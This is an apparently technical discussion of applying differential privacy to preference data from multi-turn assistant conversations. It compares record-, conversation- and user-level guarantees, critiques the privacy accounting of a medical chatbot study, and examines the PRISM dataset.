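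## Whether the guarantees fit free-text conversations with many turns

A conversation with an assistant can produce many preference records that share most of their text, so a guarantee for one record may give the person very little protection. Suppose the tenant works on the letter to her landlord over 12 turns, and in each turn the assistant offers two answers and she picks one. In the first turn, she explains the unpaid rent and the six weeks in a psychiatric ward. In the fourth, she mentions that her sister is lending her half the money. In the ninth, she names her diagnosis and asks whether the landlord could find out.

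The evening's conversation produces 12 preference records. The prompt in each record is the whole conversation up to that point, so her first message appears in all 12 records and her ninth appears in 4. Removing any one record leaves the hospital stay in the other 11.

Cutting the earlier turns out of the prompt would reduce this repetition, but the reward model often needs them. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) estimates that about half of what defined a user's request in commercial chats appeared only in earlier turns. The figure was about 45% in PRISM, a public collection of live conversations (Kirk, Whitefield et al., *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). For example, a reward model that saw only "make it shorter, and leave that part out" could not judge which of two letters was better.

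### What a record-level guarantee is worth

If the developer trains with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for each record, the group privacy rule gives ε = 12 and δ ≈ 0.95 for the whole conversation. A procedure could meet that guarantee and still expose the conversation outright 95% of the time, so it gives the user almost no protection.

Most of that δ arises because the rule has to hold for every private procedure, including ones that leak far more than DP-SGD. If every training step uses all the records and adds Gaussian noise, an exact calculation for 12 records gives δ ≈ 0.009 at ε = 12, or ε ≈ 18 at the original δ of 10⁻⁵.

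For random batches, *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) and *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) had already developed the kind of calculation that Charles and colleagues used. The improvement over the generic rule matters in practice. For a run of 2,000 steps with 1% of the data in each batch and a noise multiplier of 1, TensorFlow Privacy reported an infinite ε for groups of nine or more records, because applying the generic rule required a record-level δ too small for the software to calculate reliably.

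Better accounting can't make a conversation as safe as a single record. Ganesh constructs a training problem in which the leak exactly equals the calculated bound if the attacker sees the model after every step. A stronger guarantee therefore requires more noise or extra assumptions about the training problem.

With full batches and Gaussian noise, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ limit any attacker's AUROC for detecting one record to 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. For all 12 records together, the limit is 0.99 in the worst case, where the 12 gradients all have the maximum length and point the same way. If they pointed in unrelated directions, the limit would be about 0.74. Twelve records about the same letter and hospital stay probably have fairly similar gradients, so repeating a secret also makes it easier to detect.

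### Making the conversation or the person the unit

The developer can fix this by defining neighbouring data sets as those that differ by one whole conversation. Training then works like user-wise DP-SGD, with conversations in place of people. A guarantee of ε = 1 covers everything the tenant wrote in the conversation, no matter how often she repeated a detail.

Protecting a larger unit means more noise relative to the data. Suppose a company has 100,000 conversations with 12 records each. With the conversation as the unit, it averages over 100,000 clipped gradients instead of 1.2 million, so the noise in the average is 12 times as large at the same ε. If each person had ten such conversations, making the person the unit would multiply the noise by another ten. The increase is smaller when the records are varied, as in user-wise DP-SGD.

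Capping each conversation at one record would need just as much noise and would discard eleven of the 12 choices.

The conversation is an awkward unit of privacy because people often continue the same task in another conversation. If the tenant opens a new chat the next morning to finish the letter, a conversation-level guarantee covers each chat separately, as if the two were unrelated. For an assistant whose users return, it is safer to protect all of a person's conversations together.

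### When the text reveals the choice

Label privacy fits conversations even less well than record-level privacy does. The label in a single-turn record is separate from the text, but in a conversation the answer the tenant picks usually stays in the chat and becomes part of the next prompt. Anyone who reads the prompt of the fifth record can then see what she chose in the fourth. Eleven of her 12 choices are visible this way, in text that label privacy treats as public. Flipping those labels with randomized response would not hide the choices from an attacker who knew the text.

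The choice also affects the rest of the conversation. In PRISM, participants rated up to four models' answers to their opening message, and the highest-rated model gave all the later answers. A different first choice would often have led to a different conversation, so comparing data sets that differ only in that label poorly reflects how the data were produced.

Many users also never click on a preferred answer. The tenant might write "No, he'd guess about the ward from that", and the assistant then writes a better letter. A developer can record the revised letter as preferred and the earlier one as rejected. Her sentence then provides the preference label but also reveals private information.

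Her phone could convert the sentence into a thumbs-down, randomise it, and send only the result. This works as long as the sentence doesn't reappear in the prompt of a later record. The developer also needs a classifier that recognises complaints, and training it on private chats would use part of the privacy budget. Conversation-level and user-level privacy avoid this problem because they protect the text and the choice together.

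Written feedback can contain much more information than a rating. Kirk and colleagues asked participants what had been good, bad or missing in each conversation, and the average reply was 29 words long. A reward model could learn a lot from such comments, but people may describe their own circumstances to explain why they were dissatisfied.

### Secrets that several people mention

User-level privacy covers everything the tenant writes, but not what other people write about her hospital stay. Her sister might ask the assistant how to support someone who has just come home from a psychiatric ward. Removing the tenant's account from the training data would leave her sister's question in it.

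In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) use a similar example to argue that differential privacy doesn't fit language. Alice tells Bob about her divorce, and Bob tells Charlie. Deleting Alice's messages leaves Bob's replies, which mention the divorce. Deleting every conversation Alice took part in still leaves the one between Bob and Charlie. They also found an email in which an Enron employee sent his wife's social security number to a colleague. She hadn't written anything in the collection, so no guarantee based on her own contributions could protect her.

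This problem is probably less severe for an AI assistant than for email, since each conversation usually involves only one person. Brown and colleagues accept that DP can protect a secret confined to one user's text, such as their search history. Much of what people tell an assistant is more like a search history than an email thread.

When a few people mention the same secret, a user-level guarantee still limits what an attacker can infer. If ε = 1 for each person, the exact calculation gives a combined ε of about 3.4 for three people at the same δ. But the guarantee offers no useful protection for a secret like the Panama Papers investigation, which more than 300 journalists discussed for a year before publishing. Brown and colleagues use that case to argue that no number of people makes a secret safe to reveal. The guarantee, however, weakens as more people contribute the information,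 regardless of why they knew it.

Adding enough noise to hide any 300 people wouldn't solve this, because the model would then also be unable to learn a harmless preference that only 300 people share. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what the text means, but DP-SGD limits every contribution regardless of its meaning.

### People who return for months

A privacy budget usually covers one training run, but a company may train a new reward model every month. Suppose the tenant uses the assistant regularly, and each monthly run trains on her data with a user-level ε of 1. The table shows her total ε at δ = 10⁻⁵, again assuming full batches and Gaussian noise.

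| Time | Total ε by simple addition | Total ε by exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 12 | 4.0 |
| 3 years | 36 | 7.7 |
| 5 years | 60 | 10.5 |

The exact total ε grows more slowly than the number of models, but after five years it is too large for the guarantee to rule out much. Using only the latest month's records in each run doesn't help a user who contributes new records every month. Companies should therefore state both the size of a user-level ε and the period it covers.

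To limit the total privacy loss, a company could let each person's data enter only a fixed number of training runs. The newest models would learn nothing from the recent choices of long-standing users, whose needs may have changed. The company could also use the privacy budget once to generate synthetic records, but these would gradually go out of date.

Some conversations become less sensitive with age, but others remain sensitive for life, so age alone doesn't justify starting a new budget each year. Brown and colleagues point out that the findings of the Panama Papers investigation became public, while the identities of the journalists' sources must stay secret indefinitely. Disclosing the tenant's diagnosis could harm her as much in five years as today. If she deletes her account, the company can leave her conversations out of future training runs, but the models it has already released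 don't change. Only the noise added during their training limits what they reveal about her.

### Whether this is what people mean by privacy

Brown and colleagues mainly object that people judge privacy by whether information goes to the right recipient in the right circumstances. They rely on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which describes a flow of information by five features: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the conditions under which it is shared. Changing any of them can turn an acceptable disclosure into a violation. The tenant can tell her sister about the ward but not want her landlord to know, and her sister protects her by judging whom to tell.

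DP includes none of these features. A training procedure can have a low ε even though the people in the data never expected anyone to train on their words. Brown and colleagues give the example of Crisis Text Line, a helpline that admitted sharing data to help a company train customer-service models. In their view, sharing anything from those conversations violated the callers' privacy, so adding noise during training would not have prevented the violation.

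They also doubt that users can give informed consent. Experts still only partly understand the risks, and the tenant can't consent on her sister's behalf. They conclude that developers should train shared models only on text meant for the public. A developer could then adapt a model to one person's private data, as long as no one else uses it.

The best defence of DP is that it guarantees only a limit on how much a contribution changes the trained model. Brown and colleagues accept that this limit holds however the records are related, and that users are better off if a company trains with DP than if it trains the same model without it. The weaknesses they describe are serious when a company tells users that DP keeps their secrets safe, but much less serious when it says that a user's conversations have only a small, known effect on the model.

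That answer doesn't settle whether the company should use the conversations at all. If someone objects to any use of her letter, even a very small ε doesn't address her objection. She is objecting to use without permission, so the company has to deal with that separately by asking for her consent or leaving her data out.

Brown and colleagues argued in 2022 that software could not recognise an indirect reference to a secret, such as a question about custody that implies a divorce. Current language models can often recognise such references. But their argument that the text may lack the necessary context still applies, because even a perfect reader of the tenant's messages wouldn't know which friends she had told.

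### Staff who read chats, and text the model sees later

DP doesn't protect the tenant from employees or contractors who read her conversation while labelling answers, investigating complaints or checking for abuse. The company has to limit this exposure by restricting access and deleting conversations it no longer needs. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* also concludes that protecting conversation logs depends on access control and data minimisation, and that superficial redaction isn't enough.

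DP training also doesn't protect text in the model's prompt. If an assistant stores notes about the tenant's hospital stay and adds them to a later prompt, the model can repeat them exactly. Someone who shares her account could see them, even if the company trained the model with ε = 0.1.

*PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) describes a medical chatbot trained with privacy guarantees. These guarantees cover the patients in the training data, but they don't limit what the service stores or reveals about the patient using it now. The paper makes this limit easy to miss when it says that the deployed chatbot processes users' prompts while "inheriting" the guarantees from training.

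### Changing the text before anyone collects it

A developer could avoid some of these problems by altering the text on the user's device. The simplest way is to remove names, addresses and other identifiers. Kirk and colleagues checked PRISM for personal information and replaced participants' identities with pseudonyms. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports that participants in the Community Alignment data set were instead asked to stay anonymous.

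*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a more elaborate procedure. The study's website collected no names, email addresses or IP addresses, and it told participants twice not to enter sensitive details such as health information. The researchers still scanned and redacted the text because people might disclose something anyway. They also kept no key linking the answers to accounts on the recruitment platform, and concluded that nobody could re-identify the released data. Even without a key, however, someone may still recognise a participant from what they wrote.

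Instructions like these suit a study better than a real assistant. The tenant has to explain why she fell behind on the rent to get help with her letter. If people like her followed the instructions, the reward model would learn nothing about the conversations in which discretion matters most.

Redaction works best on information with a fixed format. Software can easily find a social security number written as digits, but Brown and colleagues show how the same number can be spelled out in words, which makes it harder to find. Software has even more trouble finding a secret with no fixed format, such as the combination of details in Cho and Sun's question from a patient with Parkinson's disease.

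The evidence suggests that people can be re-identified from redacted text, but it is incomplete. Brown and colleagues cite an attack on models trained on de-identified clinical notes, in which more than 4% of the generated sentences containing a patient's name also contained one of that patient's true conditions. Many conditions are common, so some of those matches would occur by chance. Kirk and colleagues say that a risk of re-identification remains in PRISM despite their precautions. Neither example shows how often an attacker would succeed against redacted preference records, and redaction doesn't formally guarantee any limit on that rate.

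### Adding noise to words

A phone could obtain a formal guarantee by applying randomized response to each word before sending it, with the whole vocabulary as the options. With 50,000 words and ε = 1, the phone would send the true word about once in 18,000 times, which destroys the message. Keeping 90% of the words requires ε ≈ 13 for each word. The average prompt in PRISM has 13 words, so the total ε for a prompt of that length is about 169, which makes the formal guarantee meaningless.

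A weaker definition lets the protection depend on how similar two words are. The phone represents each word as a list of numbers, adds noise to the list, and sends the word whose list is nearest to the result. For two words a distance t apart, the chance of any particular output differs by a factor of at most e^(ε·t). This makes similar words hard to tell apart but leaves very different ones easy to distinguish. The phone might replace "ward" with "clinic", which keeps the sentence readable but still reveals that the tenant was ill. The numbers of words and turns also stay the same.

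In private paraphrasing, a language model on the phone rewrites the whole message, choosing each token (a word or part of one) at random according to the model's scores. If the phone limits those scores to a range of width W and samples at temperature T, each token has a privacy loss of at most 2W/T. With W = 10 and T = 1, a 20-token paraphrase has a total ε of 400. Reducing the total to 10 requires T = 40. At that temperature, the highest-scoring token is at most 1.28 times as likely as the lowest-scoring one, so the paraphrase is almost random text.

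These figures are upper limits, so a fluent paraphrase may reveal less than the formula allows. It can remove unusual phrases that would help someone recognise the writer. But a good paraphrase keeps the meaning, so it keeps the mention of the hospital stay unless the model has instructions to remove it.

Changing the text can also hurt preference learning, because the label may no longer fit. The tenant preferred the letter that said "a period of illness" to the one that named the hospital. If a paraphrase turns both into "a hospital stay", the reason for her choice disappears. The reward model is then fitted to some other difference between the letters, perhaps their length. Adding noise during training avoids this because it leaves the records intact, but a trusted party or a protected server must process the original text.

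### PrivMedChat: private training on medical dialogue

Bhujel tested private RLHF on de-identified dialogues between patients and doctors, which resemble the tenant's conversations more closely than film reviews or Reddit summaries do. Bhujel treats the dialogues as sensitive because rare combinations of symptoms may still identify someone. PrivMedChat starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and adds noise during fine-tuning, reward model training and PPO.

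For each preference record, Bhujel used the doctor's real reply as the preferred answer and had another language model write a less expert one as the rejected answer, so the records contain no actual choices between answers. The reward model therefore learns to tell a doctor's replies from a model's imitation of a non-expert, and may do so partly by writing style.

PrivMedChat's privacy guarantee covers one training example. If a dialogue with several turns yields several examples, the guarantee applies to each one separately, and the patient's protection is weaker. Bhujel acknowledges that a medical service may need conversation-level or user-level privacy and leaves both as extensions. The data already contain conversation identifiers, which Bhujel used to avoid splitting a conversation between the training and test sets. A later version could use them to group the gradients by conversation.

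The table compares models at different values of ε, all with δ = 10⁻⁵. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the doctors' replies, and lower is better. PubMedQA is a biomedical question-answering test. The last column gives the range of AUROC across six membership inference attacks.

| Model | Perplexity | PubMedQA | Attack AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 37.3 | 55.4% | 0.50–0.52 |
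| Fine-tuning without privacy | 20.0 | 64.2% | 0.52–0.55 |
| Fine-tuning and PPO without privacy | 20.1 | 63.6% | 0.52–0.55 |
| PrivMedChat, ε = 1 | 25.3 | 55.2% | 0.52–0.56 |
| PrivMedChat, ε = 3 | 24.8 | 53.6% | 0.51–0.54 |
| PrivMedChat, ε = 5 | 25.0 | 54.6% | 0.51–0.54 |
| PrivMedChat, ε = 7 | 24.5 | 54.6% | 0.51–0.55 |

PrivMedChat kept 70% to 75% of the improvement in perplexity but none of the improvement on PubMedQA, where it tended to answer "yes". Bhujel attributes this tendency to privacy noise, but the untuned model had it too, getting every "yes" question right but fewer than 1% of the "no" questions. Private training therefore probably didn't cause the tendency, although it failed to correct it.

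The preference stage seemed to improve the answers in one comparison. Three language models rated answers to 400 prompts, and the average overall score was 2.48 after private fine-tuning and 2.86 for the full method at ε = 7. The comparison leaves out PPO without privacy, so it doesn't show how much the noise reduced quality. It also leaves out the untuned model, which might have scored higher than either.

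The safety results are too close to support a clear conclusion. Automatic checks flagged between 1.4% and 3.0% of PrivMedChat's answers as hallucinations, compared with 0.8% for PPO without privacy and 1.0% for the model before tuning. Each test used 500 prompts, so a difference of one percentage point is five answers. Bhujel notes that these checks can't replace a clinician's judgement.

### Problems with PrivMedChat's privacy evidence

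The attack results don't show that the noise protected patients, because the attacks barely worked on the models without privacy either. Bhujel trained one model for 20 passes through the data so that it would memorise more, but the six attacks still scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on it. Bhujel also planted 25 artificial secrets in the training data, and none of the models reproduced any of them.

The stated totals for ε also appear too low. Bhujel writes that the total is the sum of the ε values for the three stages, but the accounting table lists the full labelled value for each stage. By the paper's rule, the version labelled ε = 7 has a total of 21, and the version labelled ε = 1 has a total of 3. A better composition theorem could reduce these sums, but not to the ε of a single stage, because the stages use the same dialogues.

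The paper also lists effective batch sizes of 16 to 64, but the sampling rates in the accounting table correspond to batches of 4 for fine-tuning and 2 for the reward model. If training used the larger batches with the same noise multiplier, the true guarantee is weaker than the one in the table.

The reward model's adapter has about 3.4 million parameters, and the noise multiplier at ε = 1 was 0.76. If the model was really trained with batches of 2, each step's noise was about 700 times as long as the longest possible average gradient. Even if every gradient over all 41,115 steps pointed the same way, the accumulated noise would be about 3.5 times as long as the accumulated signal. The evaluation doesn't include the reward model's accuracy, which would show whether the model learned anything. PrivMedChat shows that the full pipeline runs on medical dialogue, but its values of ε need checking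 before anyone relies on them.

### PRISM: much text from few people

PRISM shows why user-level privacy is difficult even with a carefully collected data set. It contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, with 27,172 turns and 68,371 rated answers. Each person contributed about five conversations and 18 turns on average. Many participants discussed abortion, religion, disputes at work or intimate relationships because Kirk and colleagues asked for conversations about values and controversial subjects.

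In PRISM, a common ID links each participant's conversations to a survey with their age, gender, ethnicity, religion and country. The participants were born in 75 countries, an average of 20 people per country, so a few of these details could single someone out. PRISM was released publicly with the participants' consent, but a company that recruited its own panel of users would have private data with the same structure.

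Suppose such a company trains on data like PRISM's with full batches, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and treats each turn as one preference record. The table compares the accumulated noise with the longest possible accumulated gradient. Their ratio doesn't depend on the number of training steps, because the accumulated noise must grow in proportion to the steps to keep ε at 1.

| Unit | Number of units | Reward head, 2,048 weights | Adapter, 0.9 million parameters |
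|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 27,172 | 0.006 | 0.13 |
| Conversation | 8,011 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Person | 1,500 | 0.11 | 2.4 |

Protecting each person rather than each turn makes the noise vector 18 times as long. A small reward head might still learn something, but an adapter would receive more noise than signal even if all 1,500 people agreed. They don't, especially on the subjects in PRISM, so the real average gradient would be much shorter than the table assumes. Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of the 21 models varied considerably between random samples of 100 people. With so few people, sampling error affects a reward model as well as privacy noise.

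If 27,172 people each judged one turn, the user-level noise would fall to the turn-level figures in the table. But the company would lose the long conversations, so it could not learn how someone's preferences depend on what they said earlier.

It would also lose the repeated choices that reveal an individual's taste. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses PRISM to study personalised tuning because few other data sets link detailed profiles to preferences in conversations. Personalisation needs a model that responds strongly to one person's data, which user-level DP prevents in a shared model. The company could still tune a copy of the shared model on each person's device without noise, but the average participant's 18 turns would give it very little to learn from.
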